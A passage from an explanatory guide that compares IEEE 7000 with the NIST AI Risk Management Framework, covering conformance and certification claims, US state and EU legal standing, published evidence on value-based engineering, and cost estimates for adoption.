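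An organisation that uses the AI RMF now should save a copy of version 1.0 and record the version number in its documents. It can keep working towards any outcome that NIST later deletes, because the framework is voluntary. Deleting a reference to equity would not change the organisation's duties under discrimination law. Identifying those duties is part of GOVERN 1.1, the framework's first subcategory.

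## Showing others that the work was done

A company that has worked through IEEE 7000 or the AI RMF often wants to show this to others, such as a hospital choosing between suppliers or a regulator investigating a complaint. A false claim to conform to IEEE 7000 is much easier to disprove than a false claim to follow the AI RMF, because IEEE 7000 contains requirements that a project either met or did not.

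### Conformance to IEEE 7000

To conform under Clause 4 of IEEE 7000, a project must meet the "shall" requirements, and ISO/IEC/IEEE permits no deviation from them. The notes and all ten annexes contain no such requirements. Each of the five processes lists its outcomes, tasks, inputs and outputs, so an auditor can check them one by one. According to The Art of Service's *IEEE 7000*, a compliance vendor's summary, the tasks include validating the EVRs with stakeholders and getting the ranked values approved. A team that wrote excellent EVRs but didn't show them to any stakeholder would therefore have trouble claiming conformance.

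A claim of conformity to IEEE 7000 applies to a project. ISO/IEC/IEEE refers to "projects conforming" to the standard and cautions that using it does not imply that the organisation is ethical in the rest of its business. A supplier that says "our company conforms to IEEE 7000" should be able to say which product it means.

IEEE does not verify the standard's content and leaves legal compliance to the user. According to the notices in ISO/IEC/IEEE, it also supplies the text "AS IS" and "WITH ALL FAULTS" and does not guarantee safety, security or health. So a company cannot use its conformance to IEEE 7000 as proof that its product is lawful or safe.

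IEEE also refuses to interpret its standards for users. If a company asks five of its own employees to imagine what patients want, and an auditor objects that these are not the stakeholders the standard refers to, IEEE will not settle the dispute. A buyer who makes conformance a condition of a contract should name someone to settle such disputes.

### What a company can claim under the AI RMF

The AI RMF has no requirements to conform to, and NIST issues no certificate. A consultant can sell a company an "AI RMF certificate", but it records the consultant's opinion, based on criteria the consultant chose.

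A useful claim must give the details that the framework leaves open. In the example of the invented website that ranks medical specialists, a clinic would learn almost nothing if the company wrote only "we follow the NIST framework". The company could instead write that it used version 1.0 for its ranking system, that it allows at most 3 per cent of urgent patients in each language group to reach the wrong field, and that in its last test the figure was 2.5 per cent among patients who are not fluent. The clinic could then ask for the test, repeat it and find out if the claim was false.

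### Certification under CertifAIEd

IEEE certifies products under a separate programme, IEEE CertifAIEd (formerly the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, or ECPAIS). The programme has its own criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Conforming to IEEE 7000 is not enough to earn the CertifAIEd mark, nor does the mark show that the maker used the standard. Both include a document called the Case for Ethics, which IEEE 7000 covers in an informative annex and a company must submit when seeking certification.

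According to IEEE, certification has four phases:

1. Enquiry: the company and IEEE's experts agree on the system's ethical scope, complexity and impact.
2. Ethics profiling: they work out the ethical risks and which criteria apply.
3. Assessment: the company collects evidence for each criterion. An authorised assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence. The company then submits its Case for Ethics, which argues that the system and its use are ethically sound.
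4. Certification: an authorised certifier reviews the case independently and reports how far the product meets each criterion. If the result is good enough, the certifier grants the mark, and the product goes into a public registry.

The separate certifier is an important safeguard, because the assessor has spent weeks or months helping the company improve its evidence and may want it to succeed. But the evidence still comes mainly from the company, and the mark's value depends on the scope agreed at the start. The specialist website could submit its booking form, which raises almost no ethical questions, and leave out the ranking, which can hurt people. The mark would be genuine but would not cover the ranking.

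Little has been published about what certification has achieved. The best-known case is the City of Vienna's. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the city's utility group, Wiener Stadtwerke, wrote the account that IEEE links to, so it comes from the applicant's side. Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* reports 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, but a buyer would learn more from the number of products in the registry and the number that failed certification.

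In 2026, IEEE added a cheaper option. A lead assessor who passes a further course can buy a licence, review a product alone and let the company use the label "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE calls this a "basic review" and says it does not meet the requirements for certification. New lead assessors pay 999 US dollars a year, and the company pays a listing fee of 499 dollars a year for each product in the assessment registry. The company can upgrade to full certification for a one-time fee of 2,999 dollars, minus the listing fee.

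This gives small companies an affordable start, but it also creates two labels that a hurried customer will confuse. None of the steps IEEE lists for the cheaper label involves a separate certifier. Even 2,999 dollars would pay for only a few days of an expert's time, so a customer should ask how long the certifier spent on the product. ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* explains that IEEE also certifies people under the same name. An employee with that certificate has passed a course, but the employer's products may never have been reviewed.

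### The AI RMF in US state law

Advice to follow the AI RMF because of Colorado law is out of date, though many articles still give it. Under the state's 2024 act, developers of high-risk AI systems and the companies using them ("deployers") would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an affirmative defence, which would have let a company that broke the rules escape liability if it complied with a recognised risk management framework and took steps to find and correct violations. Deployers could have shown reasonable care by running a risk programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

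None of this ever applied. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that lawmakers delayed the start from February to June 2026, and that the governor then signed a replacement on 14 May. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not mention NIST. Instead of the defence, a company gets 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general gives notice (Byte Back, 2026). The attorney general can skip this period if the company broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030.

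Files that a company built for the AI RMF will still save it work in Colorado. Developers have to give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both have to keep records for at least three years. But the files give the company no legal protection, and the act states that even full compliance with it is no defence under other laws. The details may change again, because the attorney general still has to issue rules and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* predicts opposition from the federal government, which had already joined a lawsuit by X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the 2024 act.

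Texas does have a defence that names NIST, in force since 1 January 2026, but it is narrower than many summaries suggest. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a court may not find a company liable if the company itself discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- Feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes there was a violation.
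- Testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave.
- Following guidelines from state agencies.
- An internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI.

DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as a defence by itself. The act's grammar supports a stricter reading, in which the company must also have discovered the violation itself, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* agrees. On this reading, a company that finds its violation by testing can use the defence without following a framework, while a company that follows NIST's guidance perfectly cannot use it if it learns of the violation from the attorney general.

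Lawmakers named the Generative AI Profile rather than the main framework, so a company that has worked only through the framework's four functions may not qualify. They also specified the profile's "most recent version", so a company has to keep up with NIST's revisions.

Many well-meaning companies will never need the defence, because the Texas act mostly bans deliberate conduct, such as building a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove intent, so the 14 per cent error rate among patients who were not fluent in the specialist website's first test would probably not have broken the act. Companies are also presumed to have used reasonable care, even if they have not used NIST's framework, and they get 60 days to correct a violation. The penalty for a violation that a company cannot correct is 80,000 to 200,000 dollars.

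Other states require disclosure or planning. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that developers of the most advanced models in California have to publish whether and how they use national and international standards, and that New York has a similar rule. In Montana, companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure need a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. The AI RMF is still voluntary at the federal level, but an agency that buys AI can require it in a contract, as any other customer can.

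### In court

Even without a statute, a US court can consider industry standards when it decides whether a company was careless. Fryc argues that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF in this way and that these frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements". The cases Fryc cites support a weaker conclusion, that judges admit industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence in disputes about schools, cruise ships and cars, among other things. In none of them did a court judge an AI company by NIST's framework. A lawyer can reasonably expect that to happen, and IEEE 7000 could come up in the same way.

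Following a standard also has limits as a defence. Fryc lists cases in which manufacturers followed industry standards but did not escape punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct. One manufacturer had resisted a safer design for economic reasons. Another knew about a remaining risk and neither fixed it nor warned people.

That last case matters for anyone who keeps a Value Register or documents risks under the NIST framework, because the entry for a residual risk proves that the company knew about it. In the constructed telemedicine example, the head of engineering signed off on a one-in-ten chance each year that a stranger would read patients' records. If that happened, the patients' lawyers would ask for the signed page first. A company that wrote less down to protect itself would have no evidence of care either. It does better to record the risk with the reason for accepting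 it, and to warn the people who bear it.

### IEEE's standing under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a company can gain a legal advantage from following a standard only if the standard is harmonised. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, explains that a system developed following such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act. Authorities then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

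Three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Commission then reviews each text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that one AI standard, EN 18286:2026, completed this process on 14 October 2026. IEEE is not one of the three organisations, so its standards do not give the presumption of conformity by themselves, and neither does the AI RMF.

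In *AI Watch*, the Commission's scientists Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared a selection of IEEE standards and certification criteria with the proposed AI Act. They found that several contained "highly relevant technical content" and that some covered gaps in the standards then available. They recommended that Europe's standards writers consider adopting or developing parts of them.

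The report is good evidence that the IEEE texts have useful content, but a supplier that cites it as European approval overstates it. It compared the texts with a draft of the Act and does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* later found that other international standards already covered part of the Act, and that the Europeans planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with their own standards.

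Adoption by ISO and IEC helps IEEE 7000 somewhat by making it an international standard. Some public buyers prefer international standards, and CEN and CENELEC can turn them into European ones, though the Commission would still have to cite the result. Adoption may also help in Texas, where a company could argue that IEEE 7000 is an "internationally recognized" framework. It would be harder to argue that IEEE 7000 is a risk management framework for AI, as the Texas wording also requires, because it is a design process for all kinds of systems.

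In its marketing for CertifAIEd, IEEE goes further than it does in its standards, saying that the programme "aligns with emerging requirements, including the EU AI Act". A company with the mark would still have to prove that it meets each legal requirement, though it could reuse some of the evidence. It should also check the dates, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

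The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Place | What following the AI RMF brings | What following IEEE 7000 brings |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A defence, if an internal review finds the violation and the company substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile | Possibly the same, as "another" recognised framework |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No defence or presumption | No defence or presumption |
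| California and New York, advanced models | Something to disclose | Something to disclose |
| US courts | Possible evidence of reasonable care | Possible evidence of reasonable care |
| EU AI Act | No presumption of conformity | No presumption of conformity |

### What to ask for

A label on a website should lead readers to ask for evidence. The next table shows the most that each common claim can mean and which documents would support it.

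| Claim | The most it can mean | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "This project conforms to IEEE 7000" | The team carried out every required task | The stakeholder list, the approved ranking, the Value Register, the test results, and the name of whoever checked conformance |
| "IEEE CertifAIEd" on a product | A certifier found that the product met the criteria that applied | The registry entry, the agreed scope, the product version and the whole assessment report |
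| "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" | One licensed assessor made a basic review | The same documents, and a list of what the assessor did not examine |
| "We follow the NIST AI RMF" | The company worked towards some of the outcomes | The version, the outcomes it chose, its dated risk tolerance, results for each group of users, and examples of systems it changed or stopped |

A buyer has the most power before signing, when it can still write a threshold into the contract. An auditor usually has more time and should pick the samples instead of accepting the ones on offer. A regulator can demand documents. In Texas, after a complaint, the attorney general can ask for the system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, the metrics the company uses to judge it, its known limitations and the monitoring after launch. A company that has done the work under either IEEE 7000 or the AI RMF should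 be able to answer within days, and if it needs two months, it probably hadn't written the documents before the request.

Paper compliance is easiest to spot by starting with evidence from outside the file. Suppose an auditor visits the company that runs the specialist website and asks for last month's complaints. One patient, who speaks the local language badly, described chest pain and got an appointment with a skin specialist. In the company's records, the auditor finds this risk and the rule that a nurse should call such patients. But the monthly checks stopped in April, and the supplier replaced the language model in May. The company did the original work but has relied on it ever since, and an auditor who read only the file might have been impressed.

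Other signs are easier to spot. Whole paragraphs may match NIST's Playbook word for word, or the files for a chatbot and a payroll system may list identical risks. Sometimes nobody on the engineering team has heard of the document that supposedly guided the design. It helps to ask the engineers what the company built differently because of the process. If the team did the work, someone can usually recall a disagreement about it.

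### Whether a checkable standard proves more

Supporters of IEEE 7000 can argue that a claim people can check is more useful than one they can't. A supplier that falsely claims conformance risks losing a contract or a lawsuit, so careless companies have a reason not to make the claim. Critics can reply that an auditor can only check whether the team followed the process. The mayor's office in the face-recognition example could conform in full and still watch everyone in the city, and IEEE does not promise that a conforming system will be ethical.

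Both sides are partly right, and a small calculation with invented numbers helps to distinguish their points. Of 100 suppliers, 30 sell a product with a serious ethical flaw. A buyer wants to know how much each claim should change its mind.

| Claim | Sound products with the claim | Flawed products with the claim | Share of claimants with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim needed | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30% |
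| "We follow the AI RMF" | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 30% |
| Conformance to IEEE 7000, properly audited | 42 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 18% |
| Conformance to IEEE 7000, on paper only | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 30% |

Conformance is evidence about a product only if makers of flawed products find it harder to conform. Even then it is far from proof, since nearly one in five of the audited suppliers still has a serious flaw. The buyer learns nothing if makers of flawed products can conform just as easily as others by producing documents. Requirements therefore don't make the standard stronger unless an auditor is willing to fail suppliers.

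The calculation also uses the vaguest version of the AI RMF claim. The specialist website's statement is about the product itself, so a clinic could check it whichever framework the company used. A project that conforms to IEEE 7000 can also provide product claims that a clinic could check, if its EVRs have thresholds and the company is willing to show them. A buyer who has to choose between a certificate and a test result should choose the test result, but should also ask who selected the test cases.

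## Evidence on whether the procedures change what gets built

An audit can show that a team followed IEEE 7000, but not whether the product is better as a result. In the most detailed test of the method, students in a university course in Vienna named far more values and harms when they answered the method's ethical questions than when they wrote an ordinary product plan. They never built the products, so the test could not show whether the method prevents harm. The AI RMF is even harder to test, because two companies can use it and do quite different work.

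### Ethical questions and product roadmaps

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared the three ethical questions with product roadmapping, a common technique in which a team plans future features by looking at new technology, competitors and customers' needs. Seventy-one students in a master's programme on information systems each worked on one of three products: an app that organises bike couriers' food deliveries, a smart teddy bear for young children, or the telemedicine platform TM.

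The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and wrote a product roadmap. Several weeks later, after six hours on the theories behind the ethical questions, they answered the questions for the same product and suggested features in response. If a student repeated an idea, the researchers counted it only the first time.

The table gives the average per student, or per team for the telemedicine platform. A "value idea" is one that names or implies a value, as encryption implies security.

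| Product | Participants | Value ideas, roadmap | New value ideas, ethical questions | Harms, roadmap | Harms, ethical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike courier app | 12 students | 3.9 | 19.4 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Smart teddy bear | 24 students | 4.4 | 16.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Telemedicine platform | 35 students in 18 teams | 7.7 | 18.9 | 0 | 9.8 |

Over half of the roadmap ideas were plain features, such as a scheduling function. In the second task, the students thought of exhausted couriers who felt powerless, and of children who became less creative because they always played with a digital toy. They also added an average of five stakeholder groups to the two in their roadmaps.

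On average, the question about consequences produced 9.3 new value ideas, the one about character 5.9 and the one about duty 2.5. A team that asked only about consequences would therefore have found about half of the new ideas and missed nearly all the effects on character, since 44 of the 47 virtues identified in the study came from the question about character.

Roadmaps produced more ideas about technical values such as security and ease of maintenance. These made up about 180 of the 291 value ideas in the roadmaps (62 per cent), but only about 60 of the 1,264 in the ethical analyses (5 per cent of a total that includes repeats). A company that replaced its roadmap with the ethical questions could therefore miss many ordinary engineering concerns. Bednar and Spiekermann recommend using both.

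Both techniques did a poor job of drawing out environmental values. The students thought of only one, a greener city with food deliveries by bike. Nobody mentioned the electronic waste from smart teddy bears or the energy that their AI functions would use. Bednar and Spiekermann do not know whether the instructions or the ethical theories were at fault. IEEE 7000 asks management to consider the environment when ranking values, but by then a team may have no environmental value on its list. A Value Lead should probably ask about the environment separately.

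### Why the difference may be smaller in a company

The comparison of harms is lopsided because students had to identify harms only in the second task. In the first, they had to plan attractive features. A better comparison would include a group that heard no moral philosophy but had to list ways the product could hurt someone. If students in that group also found ten harms each, a company could get much of the benefit by simply asking how its product could hurt someone.

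The students also all did the tasks in the same order, so by the second task they had already spent time on the product and had more training. Removing repeated ideas made the count of new ideas stricter, but it could not remove the advantage of considering the product a second time.

It also distorted the results on originality. According to Bednar and Spiekermann's score, about 70 per cent of participants named the average roadmap idea, and about 40 per cent named the average idea from the ethical questions. But a student who had already written "IT security" in the roadmap could not count it again, and this excluded many of the most common ideas from the second task. The average idea there would have looked rarer even if the questions had no effect on creativity. The same problem affects the comparison between the three ethical questions, because the question about consequences always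 came first.

The students had substantial training in computing and business, so they are a reasonable substitute for junior product planners but a poor one for couriers, parents or patients. Experienced planners might also do better with a roadmap because they know their industry. Many companies have lawyers and security staff who look for problems separately, so a company's ordinary process would usually find at least some harms.

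Spiekermann wrote the first draft of the standard, and Bednar was one of her doctoral students. Their ties to the standard are a good reason to want an independent replication, but they don't make the counts wrong. Two people coded the ideas with fairly good agreement, and the journal accepted the article after two revisions. Those ties matter more in the choice of comparison method, because almost any method that asks about harms would outperform one that doesn't.

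For the same reason, the experiment does not help a company choose between IEEE 7000 and the AI RMF. NIST also asks teams to identify harms, in the framework's MAP function, so a fair test would compare teams using the ethical questions with teams working through MAP.

### Where "ten times as many harms" comes from

Spiekermann and Winkler wrote in 2022 that the method leads to "10 times more value harm detection" than ordinary development. The published averages do not support this figure, because the roadmaps used as the baseline contained no harms and a ratio to zero is undefined.

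The claim may have come from a different one in IEEE's 2021 launch announcement for the standard, where Spiekermann said that test users had identified "ten issues per person". This matches the average in the student experiment, so the "test users" were probably these students. "Per person" is slightly wrong, since the telemedicine figure is for teams. She added that the method could lead to "fewer project risks and exponential innovation", neither of which the experiment measured.

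The number of publications can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 2020, 2022 and 2023 publications report on one body of research and should count once. *On the power of ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann-Hoff, 2020) had already described research on the same toy, delivery app and telemedicine system. The 2022 article cites a later version of that working paper for its figure of 16 to 19 values per stakeholder, which agrees with the averages in the 2023 article.

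### Two totals for the same telemedicine platform

Spiekermann and Winkler reported far higher totals of harms and benefits for TM in 2020 than in 2022. The 2020 figures are probably the number of times participants mentioned a harm or benefit, and the 2022 figures the number of different values involved. If eight teams worried about privacy, that would add eight to the 2020 total of harms and one to the 2022 total.

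| Publication | Harms | Benefits | What the figures probably count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020 | 214 | 253 | Every mention |
| Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022 | 54 | 63 | Different values harmed or supported |
| Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023 | 177 | – | Mentions, without each team's own repeats |

None of the three publications explains the difference, but the arithmetic supports this reading. The 214 harms average about 12 for each of the 18 teams, close to the ten in the 2023 article. They are very unlikely to have been 214 different values, because Bednar and Spiekermann found only 187 in all three products together. Spiekermann and colleagues found 93 different values for TM, fewer than the sum of 54 and 63, probably because some values, such as privacy, appear on both lists.

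If the 18 pairs' 177 mentions covered about 54 different harms, the average pair found about ten of them, or fewer than one in five. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different rounds of analysis, but a company that ran its own session with one pair of employees would probably miss most of the harms that 18 pairs could find.

The total can rise because the company invited more people, or because the analyst treated "loss of control" and "loss of privacy" as separate values, so a higher total does not mean a more dangerous product or a better analysis. A reviewer should look for the most serious harms and what the team did about them.

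### The Yoma project

UNICEF's Yoma, an online platform for young people in Africa, is the most interesting case because the method seems to have changed a real product's basic idea. Jordanova-Duda (2022) reports in *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* that Yoma began as a system that would use AI to identify talent and, during the work on values, became a community platform where members support each other.

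This change would probably affect much of the software. A talent-spotting system needs data on each person and a way to rank people, while a mutual support platform needs ways for members to find, trust and help one another. Some risks would also change, since a biased ranking could deny a young person an opportunity, while a mutual support platform has to deal with bullying and false identities.

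Yoma's chief technology officer, Lohan Spies, told Spiekermann in a 2021 interview that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". He said he would "definitely use it again", and valued its attention to stakeholders over what he called the usual "founder-mentality".

The 80 per cent figure is an impression Spies gave while speaking to the method's inventor. It describes how a team designs a system and does not measure how many of Yoma's features changed or how much more ethical the platform became. Yoma might have changed direction anyway after talking to young people, as many new products do once their makers meet users.

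The before-and-after description is better evidence than the percentage. To strengthen it, a researcher could compare Yoma's plans from before and after the work on values, and ask the designers which changes they had already been considering. The researcher would also need to find out whether young people used the new platform and benefited from it, since a sensible change of concept does not guarantee either.

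TM's experience was less encouraging because its chief executive was already committed to his plan. The two cases suggest that the method can change a product if the people in charge are still willing to change it, but they are too few to show how often that happens.

### What the work costs

Spiekermann told Jordanova-Duda that ethical development takes only a little more effort than ordinary development, especially at an early stage. She expects companies to make up for this through more attractive products, a better image, more motivated staff and lower legal costs. She argues that start-ups often leave legal disputes out of their business plans and then have to spend heavily on them.

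For existing systems, Spiekermann and Winkler warn that an organisation must be ready to "heavily invest". The two statements are compatible, because Yoma's change of direction would have cost little while the system was still being planned but a great deal after launch.

Neither statement includes hours or money. The closest thing to a measurement is the several days researchers spent sorting participants' remarks about TM. If 36 people each spent three hours on the questions and two analysts then worked four eight-hour days, the total would be 108 + 64 = 172 hours. That is more than four working weeks for one person, before anyone has ranked a value or written a requirement. A large company would hardly notice this, but it is almost a full week's work for everyone at a five-person start-up.

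The savings are more speculative. To show that the method lowers legal costs, someone would have to compare similar companies with and without it over several years. Until someone does, a company should budget for the work without counting on any savings.

### Other uses of IEEE 7000

WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* names BMW and UNICEF among the organisations that successfully tested the standard, and says the City of Vienna has made it part of its strategy. This is publicity from the university where Spiekermann works. To judge whether BMW's test succeeded, a reader would need to know what the company tried to improve, what it changed and whether the change worked.

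The encyclopaedia entry *Value-based engineering* lists more varied uses. A training provider used the method to assess the introduction of its business management software. Researchers in the FEASTS project used it to examine the ethical risks and opportunities of cultured meat and seafood. The City of Vienna is including Mein Wien, its online platform for residents, in an evaluation.

These examples show that people can apply the method to very different things, but an ethical assessment of cultured meat does not test IEEE 7000. An independent evaluation would have to determine whether the method found something that another method missed, and whether anyone acted on it. The evaluators should not have helped write the standard or sold training in it.

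Vienna's platform could be a good test because residents already use it. The city could publish the main complaints before the work starts, the changes it makes as a result, and the complaints a year later.

### What an adoption figure for the AI RMF can mean

Companies promoting the AI RMF often quote the share of organisations that have adopted it. Such a figure is worth repeating only if readers can trace it to a survey and find out its respondents, sampling method and exact questions. Because the AI RMF has no official certificates to count, surveys normally rely on companies' own descriptions of what they do.

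Surveys can overstate how many companies use the AI RMF, because companies that manage AI risk are more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose a consultancy sends a questionnaire to 1,000 companies, and 60 of the 100 that reply say they use the framework. The consultancy could report an adoption rate of 60 per cent, but the true rate would be 6 per cent if none of the other 900 companies use it.

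The word "use" is just as slippery. Further questions might produce these invented answers from the 60 companies:

| Question | Companies answering yes |
|---|---|
| Do you use the AI RMF? | 60 |
| Can you name the outcomes you work towards? | 35 |
| Have you set a risk tolerance for at least one system? | 18 |
| Has this work led you to change or stop a system in the past year? | 7 |

An honest report on adoption could include all four numbers, but the last is the most useful for judging whether the framework affects what companies build. It still needs checking, because a company may credit the framework for a change that a customer demanded.

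Researchers can also score companies against NIST's 72 subcategories, for instance with a maturity model. If they work from public documents, the scores will mostly reflect how much a company publishes. A bank that tests its systems carefully but keeps the results confidential would score lower than a start-up that describes its practices well on its website. Interviews and internal records would make the scores more accurate, but companies with poor practices are unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

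Case studies can show how a decision came about. The most informative ones would describe a disagreement, such as one over a test result that delayed a launch, and include the dated documents. If a case study reports only that a company formed a committee and mapped its policies to NIST's four functions, readers cannot tell whether any product changed.

### How to test for fewer harms

The student experiment and the Yoma project do not show that IEEE 7000 leads to fewer incidents or less harm. The AI RMF's publication is not evidence that the framework works either, because NIST deferred evaluating its effectiveness.

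Careful companies are more likely to adopt a voluntary framework, and they would probably have fewer incidents than other companies even without it. Comparing companies that use a framework with those that don't would therefore be misleading, although it would be the easiest study to do.

Comparing reported incidents before and after adoption can also mislead, because adopting a framework may change how many incidents a company notices. Suppose a company's systems cause 20 serious incidents a year, of which it notices and reports 30 per cent, or 6. It adopts a framework and improves both its products and its monitoring. The next year there are 12 incidents, and it notices and reports 75 per cent, or 9. Incidents have fallen by 40 per cent, but reported incidents have risen by 50 per cent.

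A large public buyer could avoid both problems by randomly assigning new AI projects to three groups. The first would follow ordinary practice, with one meeting about what could go wrong. The second would follow IEEE 7000, and the third would work towards a fixed list of AI RMF outcomes. All three groups would get the same budget and record their hours, which would also help compare costs. After launch, investigators who did not know each project's group would examine the same number of cases from each system and interview people affected by it, including people who never used it.

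The study would have to be large. If 20 per cent of ordinary projects caused a serious incident in their first year and a procedure halved that rate, the buyer would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the procedure cut the rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the buyer would need about 2,300 in each group. Few buyers have that many projects, so the rarest and worst harms are the hardest to study this way.

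Researchers could start with a smaller experiment. They would give professional teams the same brief, such as a booking system for a clinic, and privately list 12 hazards taken from real failures of similar products. Each team would build a working prototype, and outside testers would count how many of the hazards it prevented. If teams working as usual prevented four on average, with a standard deviation of two, and teams using a procedure averaged six, about 17 teams in each group would be enough.

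Such an experiment would test the step that the Vienna experiment left out, because teams would score only for the hazards their prototypes prevented, not for the hazards they wrote down. It would still not measure harm to real patients, and teams would get no credit for discovering hazards that weren't on the hidden list.

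## Choosing one or using both

A team designing a new product should start with IEEE 7000, because the standard can still change what the product is. An organisation that buys AI, runs many systems or develops general-purpose models should start with the AI RMF, which is useful even to people who don't control a system's design. A small firm can use a few parts of each. Any product that could seriously hurt people needs both, since IEEE 7000 helps a team work out what to protect and the AI RMF helps the organisation keep protecting it after launch.

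### The choice by type of user

The hours in this table are rough estimates for planning. They leave out the cost of building the controls, which can be far higher.

| User | Start with | Add | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team designing a new product | IEEE 7000 | AI RMF outcomes on testing, incidents and retirement | About 400 hours |
| Firm buying AI | AI RMF, mainly GOVERN 6, MAP and MANAGE | The supplier's Value Register, if it has one | 40 to 100 hours for each important purchase |
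| Company with many systems | AI RMF for all of them | IEEE 7000 for the few that affect people most | About 1,500 hours for 60 systems |
| Developer of general-purpose models | AI RMF with the Generative AI Profile | IEEE 7000 for each product with a known use | About 2,000 hours, then permanent staff |
| Small firm | The three ethical questions in IEEE 7000 | About ten AI RMF outcomes | About 40 hours |

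Identifying values with 36 participants takes the product team about 172 hours. Writing requirements and looking for threats takes another 240 hours, or two weeks for three people. This work is best done before anyone writes software, as the founder of TM, the telemedicine start-up, discovered a year into his project.

A buyer cannot rewrite its supplier's requirements, so it cannot carry out much of IEEE 7000. It can decide what to use the system for, test the system on its own cases and prepare a fallback. A clinic that wanted to send patients to the invented specialist website could ask three doctors to judge 200 sample descriptions each, which would take 20 hours in total at two minutes per description. A firm that commissions a custom system, however, should write IEEE 7000 into the contract.

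Applying the full IEEE 7000 process to all 60 of a company's systems would take roughly 25,000 hours, or more than 14 years of one person's work. Spending four hours recording and sorting each system, then applying IEEE 7000 only to the three that matter most, would take about 1,500 hours. The sorting has to be accurate, because a dangerous system mislabeled as an internal tool would get only the four-hour review.

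The developer of a general-purpose model has no single context of use to explore, but NIST's Generative AI Profile at least lists risks that come with the technology. At ten hours each, its 200 or so suggested actions would take one person more than a year, and the developer has to revisit many of them for each new model.

In a firm of five, the full IEEE 7000 process would take two weeks of everyone's time. The firm could instead spend 15 hours answering the ethical questions together, 10 hours talking to a few outsiders and 15 hours writing down requirements, threats and controls. It shouldn't claim to conform to IEEE 7000 afterwards. A busy founder will want to skip talking to outsiders, but the firm will probably learn the most from those conversations.

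Legal needs can override all of this. A company that wants the Texas defence, for instance, should work through the Generative AI Profile whatever its size.

### A crosswalk from IEEE 7000 to the AI RMF

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page listed no crosswalk for IEEE 7000 in late June 2026. It did list several for ISO/IEC standards, and others for guidance from Singapore, South Korea and Japan. NIST sets three conditions for a listing:

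- The crosswalk matches parts of the AI RMF to a resource that anyone can use free of charge on the internet.
- It represents the AI RMF accurately.
- It does not advertise a product or service.

IEEE 7000 is free through the GET program, but only for personal use, so NIST would have to decide whether that meets its requirement for free access. NIST's page already lists crosswalks to standards that ISO sells, which suggests that NIST does not apply this requirement very strictly. Listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses it. Users can submit new crosswalks at any time, so anyone who needs a NIST-listed one to show a customer may want to check the page again.

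The crosswalk below is original and unofficial, and neither IEEE nor NIST has reviewed it.

| IEEE 7000 process | Closest parts of the AI RMF | Fit | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of Operations and Context Exploration | MAP 1 to MAP 4; GOVERN 6 for suppliers | Good | The AI RMF does not ask the team to imagine the product with a large share of its market |
| Ethical Values Elicitation and Prioritization | MAP 5; GOVERN 5 | Partial | The AI RMF has no ethical questions and no ranking of values; IEEE 7000 has no estimate of likelihood at this stage |
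| Ethical Requirements Definition | MAP 1.6 | Weak | The AI RMF asks for requirements but does not link them to values |
| Ethical Risk-Based Design | MAP 1.5; MEASURE 1 and 2; MANAGE 1 | Partial | IEEE 7000 does not list properties that every AI system should be tested for |
| Transparency Management | GOVERN 4.2; MEASURE 2.8; MANAGE 1.4 | Partial | The AI RMF spreads its records over all four functions and has no single register |

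IEEE 7000 and the AI RMF match most closely at the start, where both cover what the system is for and who will use it. They differ most on requirements, which have a whole process in IEEE 7000 but only one of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. A company that used only the AI RMF could have "the system shall treat patients fairly" on file without anyone knowing who asked for it, what it means for the software or which control ensures it.

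Several AI RMF outcomes have no real equivalent in IEEE 7000. One is GOVERN 1.6, which covers keeping an inventory of AI systems. IEEE 7000 applies to one project at a time, so a company could conform on its best-known product without knowing how many other AI systems its staff use.

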